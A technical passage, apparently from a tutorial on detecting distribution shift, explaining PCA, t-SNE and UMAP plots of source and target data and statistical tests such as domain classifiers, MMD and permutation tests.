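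The threshold also supports using similar numbers of source and target points. With unequal groups, q(1 − q)δ² has to exceed √(d/n). For 10,000 source points and 200 target points with 512 features, δ must be above 3.4. If the analyst discards all but 200 of the source points, the threshold falls to 2.1. (Keeping 400 would be very slightly better, at 2.0.)

In real embeddings, the threshold is usually higher because the variance differs greatly between directions. Suppose the three largest variances are 50, 30 and 20, and the shift lies in a direction with variance 1. The shift reaches the second axis only if 1 + δ²/4 exceeds 30, which requires δ to be greater than about 10.8. If the shift lies along the first axis instead, it appears on the plot, but a shift of 5 there is only 0.7 standard deviations.

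### Outliers and other captured axes

One extreme point can determine the direction of an axis. In a sample of 1,000, a point 100 units from the centre adds about 100²/1,000 = 10 to the variance in its own direction, more than three times the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce in the 512-feature example. The first axis then points toward this point, and the other 999 points appear as a small blob.

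The analyst should look at the original input behind an outlying point, which may be a corrupt file or a blank image, then refit without it. Lee and colleagues excluded seven people whose scores were more than six standard deviations from the mean on at least one important axis. But a target with many strange inputs has shifted, so anyone who removes outliers should report how many came from each set. The analyst can also project the excluded points onto the new axes. PCA's sensitivity to outliers gives it one advantage over t-SNE, which cannot show one point as far away from all the others, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) demonstrates.

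A small group of related points can also determine an axis. In data from African populations, Patterson and colleagues found some San individuals at each end of the fourth axis, which made little genetic sense. The cause was a few related samples that should have been excluded. In a medical study, an unexplained axis correlated with the laboratory plates used to process the samples. Colouring the points by batch, date or device can reveal such causes.

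### Looking beyond the first two axes

If the first two axes miss a shift, the simplest remedy is to plot the third against the fourth, the fifth against the sixth, and so on. For more than a few axes, it is easier to draw each set's distribution along each axis as a curve. About one axis in twenty will differ significantly at the 5% level by chance, so the reader should allow for the number of axes examined.

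Reconstruction error covers all the remaining directions at once. The analyst fits the first k components on the source, reduces each new point to its k scores, and then uses those scores to rebuild the original features:

rebuilt point = source mean + (score 1 × axis 1) + … + (score k × axis k)

The error is the distance between the original point and the rebuilt one. In the three-feature example with k = 2, the error is typically about 0.1 for source points and about 5 for target points, so the shift that was invisible on the source-fitted plot is now obvious.

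A blog post by NannyML, which makes model-monitoring software, describes this method and recommends splitting reference data into chunks, computing the average error for each, and treating a new chunk as shifted if its error is more than three standard deviations from the reference mean. The points used to fit the PCA have unusually low errors, for the same reason that their scores are unusually large, so the baseline should again come from held-out source points. An unusually low error in the target can also be a sign of shift, for example if the new inputs are less varied.

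PCA reconstruction error can detect changes that checks on single features miss. In NannyML's example, older people have higher incomes in one week and lower incomes in a later week. The distribution of each feature stays the same, but the reconstruction error increases. The method misses changes that leave every mean, standard deviation and correlation unchanged. It also misses shifts along the k axes it keeps, though a plot of those axes may show them.

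Small shifts are hard to detect this way when there are many features. In the 512-feature example with k = 2, the squared error of a source point averages about 510, with a standard deviation of 32. A shift of δ = 1 adds at most 1 to that average, which is too little to notice even with 500 points in each set. A shift of 5 in the discarded directions adds 25, which is noticeable in the averages but not in individual points.

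Finally, the analyst can plot the points along the direction that best separates the two sets. The simplest choice for this horizontal axis is the line from the source mean to the target mean, and the vertical axis can be the leading PCA component of the remaining variation. Unlike PCA, this method takes into account which set each point came from, so it can detect shifts well below the PCA threshold.

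But it will also show shifts that do not exist. Suppose the analyst uses 250 points from each set to choose the direction, again with 512 features of variance 1. Even if the two distributions are identical, the sample means will be about 2.0 apart by chance, and the plot will show the two colours separated by two standard deviations. Logistic regression can make this worse, because when there are more features than points, it can usually separate any two groups perfectly, including two random halves of the source.

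The plot should therefore show only points that were not used to choose the direction. With another 250 held-out points from each set, the distance between the colours is close to zero if there is no shift. If δ = 1, the distance on the fitted points is about 2.3, hardly more than the 2.0 that chance produces. On the held-out points, the distance is only about 0.44 and the two clouds overlap heavily, but 0.44 is about five times the standard error.

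## Drawing and reading a t-SNE plot of source and target

t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, so it can separate groups that overlap on every pair of PCA axes. Van der Maaten and Hinton (*Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, 2008) developed it from stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), an earlier method that tended to crowd points into the centre of the map.

### How t-SNE places the points

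Let Dᵢⱼ be the squared distance between points i and j in the original features. t-SNE first centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σᵢ on each point i, and uses it to turn distances into neighbour probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point except i. If there are three other points, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and 2σᵢ² is 4, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08.

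The analyst does not set the widths directly but chooses a single number, the perplexity. The software then adjusts each width until

2^H = perplexity, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial probability, and it equals k when k neighbours share the probability equally. In the three-point example it is 2.4. Points in dense regions get narrower Gaussians than isolated points do.

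Point j can be one of i's nearest neighbours without i being one of j's. t-SNE therefore combines the two probabilities, with n as the number of points:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

On the page, similarity depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between the two dots, with the sum running over all pairs:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹

The function 1/(1 + d²) has the shape of a t-distribution, which falls more slowly than a Gaussian. Suppose two points should be a hundredth as similar as two points in the same spot. They would be about 2.1 apart on the page with SNE's Gaussian, exp(−d²), but about 9.9 apart with the t-distribution, which leaves more room between groups.

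The best map is the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the q values are from the p values:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 (close neighbours drawn far apart) adds 0.023 to this cost. A pair with the values reversed (distant points drawn together) subtracts 0.002. Drawing distant points together raises the total cost only because the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for the real neighbours. t-SNE therefore mainly keeps close neighbours close.

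The software minimises the cost by gradient descent. It starts from some initial positions y and repeatedly moves each point a small step in the direction opposite to

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

Two points attract each other when their p is larger than their q, and repel each other when p is smaller. For the first few hundred steps, the software usually multiplies every p by a constant, often 12. This "early exaggeration" strengthens the attraction, so neighbours can gather into groups before the map spreads out.

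### One map for both sets

Unlike PCA, t-SNE gives positions only for the points in the run, and the original method has no fast way to add others, as Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) point out in *t-viSNE*. The usual procedure is to pool source and target, run t-SNE once, and colour the points by domain afterwards. In *Characterization of CD34+ Cells from Patients with Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, the researchers merged blood-forming cells from all patients into one dataset, recorded each cell's patient and group, and split the map by those labels after the run.

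Maps from separate t-SNE runs on the source and target cannot be compared, because neither run uses the distances between source and target points. Suppose each target input is a source input with 1,000 added to every feature. The distances within the target are the same as those within the source, so two runs from the same starting positions give identical maps, which overlap perfectly despite the shift. Separate runs can also suggest a shift that does not exist. Rotating, flipping or sliding a map does not change the loss that t-SNE minimizes, so maps of two random halves of the source may show the same group of inputs in opposite corners.

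Adding target points also moves the source points. A team that checks its data every month therefore cannot keep a fixed t-SNE map and add new points to it, as it could with PCA axes fitted on the source.

The guarantee that a fixed projection cannot create a difference does not cover t-SNE, whose layout depends on the plotted points themselves. But as in a pooled PCA plot, the colours play no part in the layout, so if the inputs are independent and nothing has shifted, they fall at random on the map, whatever islands it contains. An island may be an artefact, but if nearly all its points are target points, that still needs an explanation. (A permutation test, which reshuffles the colours many times, shows how uneven they would be by chance.)

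### Starting positions, seeds and perplexity

The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, so the finished map depends on where the points start. If the starting positions are random, the random seed determines how the clusters are arranged. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from the PCA coordinates instead, because t-SNE often misrepresents the overall arrangement of the data. Their protocol also includes a high learning rate (larger gradient descent steps) and neighbour probabilities that combine several scales.

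Initializing t-SNE with PCA makes repeated runs produce similar maps. This similarity is weak evidence that the maps are accurate, because every run starts from the same positions.

Perplexity can change what the map seems to show about a shift. Suppose 20 unusual target inputs resemble each other and nothing else in a dataset of 1,000. With a perplexity of 5, each can have all its important neighbours within the group, and the 20 points can form a separate cluster. With a perplexity of 50, the other 19 members are too few neighbours, so t-SNE must assign some of each point's neighbour probability to inputs outside the group. If those inputs are all about equally far away, they receive about 14% of the probability in total, which pulls the group towards the rest of the data.

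Typical perplexity values are between 5 and 50. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) note in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* that published rules for choosing the perplexity sometimes contradict each other. Choosing the value with the lowest final loss does not work on its own, because at the largest possible perplexity, n − 1 for n points, all the neighbour probabilities are equal and a map with every point stacked in one spot has a loss of exactly zero.

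### UMAP

Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), released in 2018, also draws neighbours close together. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together, and pushes each point away from a few others chosen at random. Unlike t-SNE, it does not require the similarities to sum to 1 over the whole dataset.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) show in *On UMAP's true loss function* that the random sampling makes the repulsion much weaker than UMAP's published formula implies. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and five random points for each link, the weight on repulsion is about 0.002 for a typical pair, whereas the formula gives almost 1. This can make shapes too compact. When they applied UMAP to 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional, it kept the circle but shrank the band almost to a line.

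Common UMAP software can add new points to a finished map, which could be useful for monitoring, but it starts each new point at a weighted average of its nearest existing neighbours' positions. Even a target input far from all the source data therefore starts among the source points.

### What a reader can take from the map

A t-SNE map is most reliable for showing which points are close neighbours. If target points are scattered evenly through a cluster of source points, the target inputs probably have source inputs among their nearest neighbours in the original high-dimensional data. This still needs checking, because a two-dimensional map cannot preserve every neighbourhood.

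van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest a check that does not depend on the map. For each point, they calculate what share of its neighbour weight goes to points with the same label, and call this precision. They use it to see whether expected classes could appear as clusters, but the label can equally be "source" or "target". With equal numbers of each, precision averages about 0.5 if the distributions are the same and approaches 1 if they are far apart. If it is near 0.5 but the map shows two separate colours, the drawing is at fault.

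The distance between two clusters in a t-SNE plot is not a reliable measure of how different they are. Once two groups share almost no neighbour probability, moving them farther apart changes the loss very little, so the final gap depends heavily on the starting positions. A target cluster far from the source may be no more unusual than one right beside it.

The size and density of an island are also unreliable signs of how spread out the original data are, because t-SNE fits a separate Gaussian width to each point. Suppose source and target form two distant groups with the same number of points, and the target's features vary ten times as much. The Gaussians around the target points will be about ten times as wide, which cancels the difference, and the two islands will look about the same size. A noisier scanner could therefore leave the target points looking no more spread out than the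 source points. Two variants, den-SNE for t-SNE and densMAP for UMAP, are designed to preserve density.

Scientists often read these distances anyway. Cashman and colleagues examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that included a plot from PCA, t-SNE, UMAP or a similar method. Comparing clusters was the most common use, in 46 papers. Many of these plots used PCA, where distances have some meaning, but Cashman and colleagues found that researchers also commonly interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them, though they give no count. Some papers also labelled the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2" or added grid lines, as if positions along the axes had meaning.

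They also found researchers using visual separation as an informal statistical test. For instance, a team with a new way of measuring honey might point to separate clusters as evidence that the method can identify which flower the honey came from. Researchers could easily use two-colour plots of source and target in the same way.

### The same map from different data

Bergam and colleagues prove that the strength of a separation cannot be read from a t-SNE map. Their proof relies on what happens when the same constant C is added to every squared distance:

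exp(−(Dᵢⱼ + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−C / 2σᵢ²)

The last factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the neighbour probability, so it cancels. If we add 100 to each squared distance in the earlier example, the distances to the three neighbours change from 1, 2 and 3 to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest neighbour was three times as far away as the nearest and is now only 4% farther, but the probabilities are still 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08.

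Suppose all source inputs are identical, all target inputs are identical, and the two groups are 1 apart. t-SNE can draw them as two separate dots. If we add 99 to the squared distance between every pair of points, points in the same group are 9.95 apart and points in different groups are 10 apart. The same map fits the original and the modified distances equally well.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. The two datasets above score 1 and 0.005. The researchers also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor had much weaker separation, but its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

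Many analysts reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. In tests that included this step, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

A large shift can still have a low silhouette score. Suppose source and target each have 512 features of variance 1, and their means are 10 apart. Two points from the same domain are typically about 32 apart and two points from different domains about 33.5, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. But the total variation distance is almost exactly 1, because the means are ten standard deviations apart. A t-SNE map with two clear clusters would fairly represent these distributions. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring an added constant may help to filter out high-dimensional noise. When they sampled two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly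 equal, but the maps still showed two groups.

t-SNE can also be less sensitive than PCA. If the means in the 512-feature example are only 4 apart and there are 500 points of each colour, PCA shows two clouds with centres about 3.7 apart. t-SNE starts from distances between individual points, which include the noise from all 512 features. Only about 65% of a typical point's 30 nearest neighbours have its own colour, so the colours would probably mix a good deal on the map. Running PCA first removes much of this noise, along with any shift that lies in the discarded components.

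Their other main result on clusters is that very similar datasets can produce completely different maps. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce could have come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by at most 1%, or by any smaller margin. They demonstrated this with 200 points that were all almost the same distance apart. They chose the changes deliberately, so ordinary measurement error might not have as large an effect, but high-dimensional data often have nearly equal distances, as in their demonstration.

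Adding one point can change a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared, though the PCA plot hardly changed. If each feature has variance 1, two ordinary points are about 63 apart but each is about 45 from the centre, so the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. An analyst could accidentally hide clusters this way, for example by plotting the average input alongside the individual ones.

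They repeated the experiment with 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each converted into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points made by averaging articles roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map.

### Distant inputs drawn among familiar ones

t-SNE also hides outliers. Every point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away its nearest neighbour is. The width of an outlier's Gaussian grows until it has as many effective neighbours as any other point, and t-SNE then draws it near some of them.

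To measure how extreme an outlier is, Bergam and colleagues take the widest empty band that separates it from all the other points and divide the band's width by the diameter of the rest of the data, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. In the original data, this ratio has no upper limit. They prove that on a t-SNE map of many points, it cannot exceed about 3.27 once gradient descent has converged.

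That limit would still allow an obvious outlier, three map-widths from everything else. The experiments are more worrying, because the ratio on the map seldom exceeded 0.2. One experiment used 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 features each. The fraudulent transactions were outliers in the original data, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. With the BBC articles, adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters, even though the outliers made up a third of the points.

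A t-SNE plot of source and target may place target inputs among the training points even when they are far from all the training data. This is most likely when the unusual inputs are few or differ from each other. If a failing detector corrupts 300 X-rays in the same way, they will be each other's nearest neighbours and will probably form a separate cluster. If it corrupts 30 X-rays in 30 different ways, each is likely to appear beside an ordinary X-ray. A reader would then see good overlap, even though the classifier is least trustworthy on these corrupted X-rays.

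Measuring the distance from each target input to its nearest source input in the original features reveals outliers that t-SNE hides. Distances from held-out source inputs to their nearest neighbors among the same source inputs provide a baseline. Switching to UMAP does not help, because Bergam and colleagues found that it also hides outliers and tends to place them deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE does.

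### The dispute over exploratory use

Researchers disagree about whether these maps are useful at all. Defenders can point to proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and by Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), summarised by Bergam and colleagues, that t-SNE will show clusters if they are sufficiently well separated in the original data. Kobak and Berens argue that t-SNE excels at revealing local structure and that careful settings avoid many of its failures. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) take a similar line in their review of the field, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. They acknowledge fundamental debates and a lack of clear guidance for users, and respond with a list of best practices.

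Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable even for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, the paper gives systematic evidence from single-cell data that the maps distort distances heavily and often misrepresent both neighbours and clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the separation conditions in the proofs.

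The proofs also establish only that well-separated clusters in the data will appear in the map. Someone reading a plot needs to infer in the other direction, from the map to the data. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues list as a known pitfall of t-SNE that clusters can appear even when the input is random.

A misleading plot can have worse consequences than a misjudged classifier. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans, which published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot appeared to show clearly defined groups, and critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

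The case for using a t-SNE map to explore source and target data seems fairly strong if the analyst treats the map as a list of places to look. The analyst can investigate an isolated cluster of target points in a minute by opening ten of the images and checking what they have in common. If they all come from one scanner, the map has been useful, however badly it distorts the distances. The case for using the map to measure a shift, or to rule one out, is much weaker.

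### Settings to vary and report

A single map cannot show which of its features would also appear with a different random seed. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* tested this with UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, making as many as 1,000 maps of each. It rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled the maps to match one another as closely as possible, and found that their stability varied widely between datasets. For one artificial dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

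They propose combining the aligned maps by taking the median position of each point. The combined maps did about as well as individual ones on most measures of quality, and using them avoids having to choose a single run. They also suggest drawing an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves between runs.

Runs can also agree on a pattern that is not in the data. UMAP maps of points from a single three-dimensional bell curve were highly stable, but all of them showed dense and sparse patches that did not reflect the true distribution. Changing the data slightly before each run helps to expose such patterns. Adding 1% or 5% random noise reduced the false structure without much effect on map quality. Heavier noise, or running on random subsamples, generally made local detail worse but improved several measures of overall arrangement. These experiments used UMAP, so the best amount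 of noise for t-SNE may differ, but the same procedure applies.

An analyst with source and target data could make a modest version of this check:

| Setting | What to try | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10, 30 and 100 | Every value tried |
| Starting positions | PCA, then five random seeds | The method and the seeds |
| Sample | Five random subsamples with equal numbers of source and target | The number of points of each colour |
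| Preprocessing | With and without PCA first | Scaling, and the number of components kept |
| Optimisation | Twice the usual number of steps | Learning rate, steps, early exaggeration and software version |

Varying one setting at a time keeps the number of maps manageable. Each map needs a control map that shows two halves of the source and uses the same settings.

Cashman and colleagues found that papers often leave out settings such as perplexity. Most of the researchers probably used the software's defaults, but a reader cannot rule out that someone tried many values and kept the most convincing picture. Anyone who publishes a single map should say how many they drew and why they chose that one. A claim that the target forms its own island is more useful with a count, such as "in 14 of 16 maps", and the share of target points in the island each time.

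## Testing whether an apparent difference is real

People often miss a shift even when they can look at the inputs. Olson and colleagues asked 60 volunteers, recruited through university mailing lists, to work out how a test set of celebrity face photographs differed from a training set. The sets differed in glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and in hats and facial hair in the other. Volunteers had 10 to 20 minutes for each task and could name up to five differences.

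The screen showed similar training and test images side by side, sorted by how unusual a detection algorithm rated them, along with a UMAP plot of the test images. In one task, each volunteer started from a single image and looked at its nearest neighbours, and in the other they started from clusters of images. Half of the volunteers used embeddings from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the rest used embeddings from a network that estimates a density ratio, which is how common an image is in one set relative to the other.

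| Difference | Found by, out of all 60 | Found with the single-image view and density-ratio embeddings, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hats | 58 | 15 |
| Smiles | 33 | 13 |
| Glasses | 26 | 7 |
| Facial hair | 15 | 6 |
| Neckties | 9 | 4 |

The volunteers also named differences that did not exist. In the first task, they named an average of 1.8 in the worst of the four conditions and 0.5 in the best. Both tasks contained a real shift, so the study didn't measure how often people would report one in unchanged data. The volunteers also didn't judge overlap in a two-colour plot, though someone looking at dots has much less information than they had.

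A statistical test checks only whether two samples this different could have come from the same distribution, but it does so more reliably than a plot. Three tests suit the kind of data people plot with PCA or t-SNE. All three can use every feature, so they can find differences that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

### The domain classifier test

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. Practitioners also call this test adversarial validation. It has four steps:

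1. Take equal numbers of source and target points, and label each point with its origin.
2. Set aside half of each set, keeping all the records from one person on the same side of the split.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining points to predict the origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the points set aside, and compare this with 50%.

If nothing has shifted, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. With N held-out points, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.5/√N, or 1.6 percentage points for N = 1,000. An accuracy of 56% on 1,000 held-out points would therefore be 3.8 standard errors above chance, and random guessing would reach it less than once in 10,000 attempts.

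The accuracy also gives a minimum for the total variation distance. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier calls "source". With equal numbers of each,

accuracy = ½ [1 + P(A in source) − P(A in target)]

Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 therefore gives the difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to A. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets, so it is at least this large. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* and show that the two quantities are equal for the best possible classifier.

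An accuracy of 56% suggests a distance of at least about 0.12. Allowing for sampling error, we can be 95% confident that it is at least 0.07. The plot may still look fully mixed. If source and target were bell curves of the same width, an ideal classifier would reach 56% when their centres were only 0.3 standard deviations apart, too small a gap to see in a scatter plot.

An accuracy close to 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be too simple to find the difference or may have had too few training examples. Trying more than one kind of classifier helps, provided the analyst chooses between them without using the held-out points.

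Accuracy is misleading when the sets differ in size. With 10,000 source points and 200 target points, a model that labels every point "source" is right 98% of the time. The usual alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Zech and colleagues also used for pneumonia detection. Here it is the probability that the classifier ranks a random target point as more target-like than a random source point, and 0.5 again means guessing.

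### The MMD test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

with σ set to the median distance between points in the pooled data. Identical points have a similarity of 1 and distant points a similarity near 0. The statistic is then

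MMD² = average similarity within source + average similarity within target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

If the averages are 0.40 within the source, 0.38 within the target and 0.37 between them, MMD² is 0.04. That number means little by itself, so the analyst compares it with what chance would produce:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of points once, and work out MMD² for the real labels.
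2. Shuffle the labels "source" and "target" among the points, and work out MMD² again from the same similarities.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If 12 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.013. This procedure is called a permutation test. If the points are independent and nothing has shifted, every way of assigning the labels is equally likely, so the real value should be typical of the shuffled values.

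MMD uses all the points for the comparison, whereas a domain classifier needs half of them for training. But MMD compares points in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. A pooled sample of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs.

### The neighbour test

The neighbour test uses a simpler version of van der Hoorn and colleagues' precision, in which every neighbour counts equally:

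1. Pool equal numbers of source and target points.
2. For each point, find its k nearest neighbours in the original features and note what share of them come from its own set.
3. Average this share over all the points.
4. Shuffle the labels 999 times, as in the MMD test, and see how often the average is as high.

Shuffling accounts for the dependence between counts, which arises because pairs of points are often each other's neighbours. A simple binomial test of whether the average share exceeds a half would be wrong here because it assumes the counts are independent.

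In the earlier example, about 65% of a typical point's neighbours shared its colour, although the t-SNE map would probably look mixed. None of the shuffles would produce a share nearly that high.

The average can hide a small pocket of unusual inputs. If 20 target points in a pooled sample of 1,000 have only each other as neighbours, they raise the average share by about 0.01. Lu and colleagues search for such pockets by averaging a domain classifier's output over each point's neighbourhood and flagging neighbourhoods where the result is far from one half. They correct for the number of neighbourhoods examined. They applied this method to recordings from self-driving test vehicles in different weeks. The flagged neighbourhoods included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and places where temporary roadworks made the cars slow down.

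The domain classifier seems the best place to start for most purposes, because its accuracy gives some indication of the size of the shift and its most confident predictions help identify inputs worth inspecting. With fewer than a few hundred points, MMD is probably the better choice.

### Shuffling the colours on a plot

An analyst can also run a permutation test on a t-SNE map of the pooled data. The analyst calculates the share of same-colour neighbours on the map, then repeats the calculation with shuffled colours. The same map works for every shuffle because t-SNE does not use the colours to place the points.

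The permutation test is valid even if the plot distorts the data badly, because the real and shuffled sample labels are applied to the same plotted points. A small p-value shows that the samples differ, but not by how much.

The points also have to be independent. Suppose five people in the source and five in the target supply 100 recordings each, and each person's recordings form a separate island. Every island then has one colour. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings mixes the colours within islands, so the real map looks unusual even if the two groups of people do not differ. Shuffling the labels by person, so that all of a person's recordings keep the same label, fixes this. Every shuffled map then also has islands of one colour, and the real map no longer looks unusual when the groups do not differ.

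The colours can influence a map indirectly, which also makes the test invalid:

- If the analyst standardised the two sets separately, or picked features because they distinguished the sets, the labels affected the positions of the points.
- If the analyst drew maps at several perplexities and kept the one with the clearest separation, the labels affected the choice of map. Choosing the settings before colouring the points avoids this. Another solution is to pick the most separated map for each shuffle too.

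The same permutation test works on a PCA plot fitted to the pooled data, but not on one fitted to the source data alone. New points shrink toward the centre of a source-only plot, so source and target points are not interchangeable, and the test could indicate a shift where there is none.

The test becomes valid again if the analyst refits PCA in every shuffle, using the points labelled "source" in that shuffle. A simpler fix is to plot the target against held-out source points, as before, and shuffle the colours only between those two groups.

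### How often the tests find a shift

Rabanser and colleagues compared many versions of these tests on two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered the test images in known ways:

- adding random noise at three strengths
- rotating, shifting and zooming the images, also at three strengths
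- making small changes designed to fool a classifier
- removing images of one class
- combining a change to the images with a change to the classes

For most of these, they set the share of affected images to 10%, 50% or 100%. They gave each method between 10 and 10,000 target images and counted how often it found a shift at the 5% significance level.

Most methods first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers. The techniques included PCA with 32 components, random projections, and trained and untrained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it). Rabanser and colleagues also used the output of an ordinary label classifier, which gives a probability for each of the ten classes.

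They then applied either MMD or, for each number, a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves. With 32 separate tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, to count as significant. They fitted the reducers on the training images and tested held-out source images against target images, so that the two samples would be interchangeable if there were no shift.

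| Method | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA, separate tests | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Label classifier's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| PCA, MMD | 15% | 38% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

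The label classifier's probabilities gave the best results overall. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, but caught up with several of the other methods on larger samples. PCA's results were ordinary and improved little with the largest samples, even though its 32 components kept about 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10, which is more than a two-dimensional plot keeps.

These rates are averages over shifts of very different severity, so a different mix of shifts would give different rates. Tests using the label classifier's probabilities always detected the shift with 100 images when the target set contained only one class and some of its images were transformed. The faintest noise went undetected at least 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

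Later work supports the original detection rates but qualifies the advice. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the tests, but not the ones that used PCA or a classifier. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the test. Random projections gave the largest differences, up to 14 points, and the researchers could not fully explain one of these.

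The repeat also shows how much detection depends on the features. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images designed to fool a classifier, separate tests on the raw pixels never detected the shift, and MMD detected it 7% of the time.

The label classifier does not detect every kind of shift well. In the chest X-ray comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on the disease classifier's own features missed a large change in the share of women, while tests on general features trained without labels usually detected it. Rabanser and colleagues had mostly changed the images or the mixture of classes, which is more likely to affect a label classifier's output, so their ranking is best read as an early result about those shifts.

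Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. An expert labels the target inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and the analyst checks the original classifier's accuracy on them. If it is much lower than on source data, the shift is probably harmful. They report that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample.

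The method selects the inputs least like the source, so accuracy on them may well be lower than accuracy on the target as a whole. It can also miss a change in the labels of inputs that resemble the source. It is most useful for checking the part of the target where a covariate shift would reduce accuracy most.

Two of the shifts that the tests detected turned out to be harmless. One was in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The source data showed each object from one side, and the target data showed it from the other. The tests detected this difference easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

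The other difference was between MNIST's official training and test images, a split that researchers usually treat as random. Many of the images that the domain classifier singled out were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. Comparing the sixes directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not appear to harm the digit classifier.

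### A perfect score in a pipe factory

In *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management*, Senoner, Kratzwald and colleagues (2023) used a t-SNE plot and a domain classifier together. They wanted to predict how many days the Norwegian engineering company Aker Solutions would take to make each section of pipe for oil platforms. The source data covered 5,830 sections for a floating production vessel, and the target data covered 3,866 sections for a later project to modify an offshore platform. Each section had 20 features, such as its length, weight and number of welds.

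On the t-SNE map, the two projects formed mostly separate clusters, which Senoner and colleagues called strong evidence of a substantial difference. They then trained a domain classifier on 100 different splits of the data. The classifier consistently told the projects apart perfectly on held-out sections, with an AUC of 1.0. The features that contributed most included minimum design temperature, insulation thickness and test pressure.

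This confirmed the difference that the map suggested and identified the features involved, which the map could not show. But the pipes need not differ in every feature to produce an AUC of 1.0. If every section in one project had a lower design temperature than any section in the other, that feature alone would be enough.

To see how the shift affected predictions, Senoner and colleagues simulated pipe sections with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. They generated the production times from a single rule for both projects, so the simulation contained covariate shift and no concept shift. They then moved the target's averages further from the source's and compared an ordinary neural network with one trained to make the two projects look alike internally:

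| Size of the shift in averages | Ordinary network's mean error | Adapted network's mean error |
|---|---|---|
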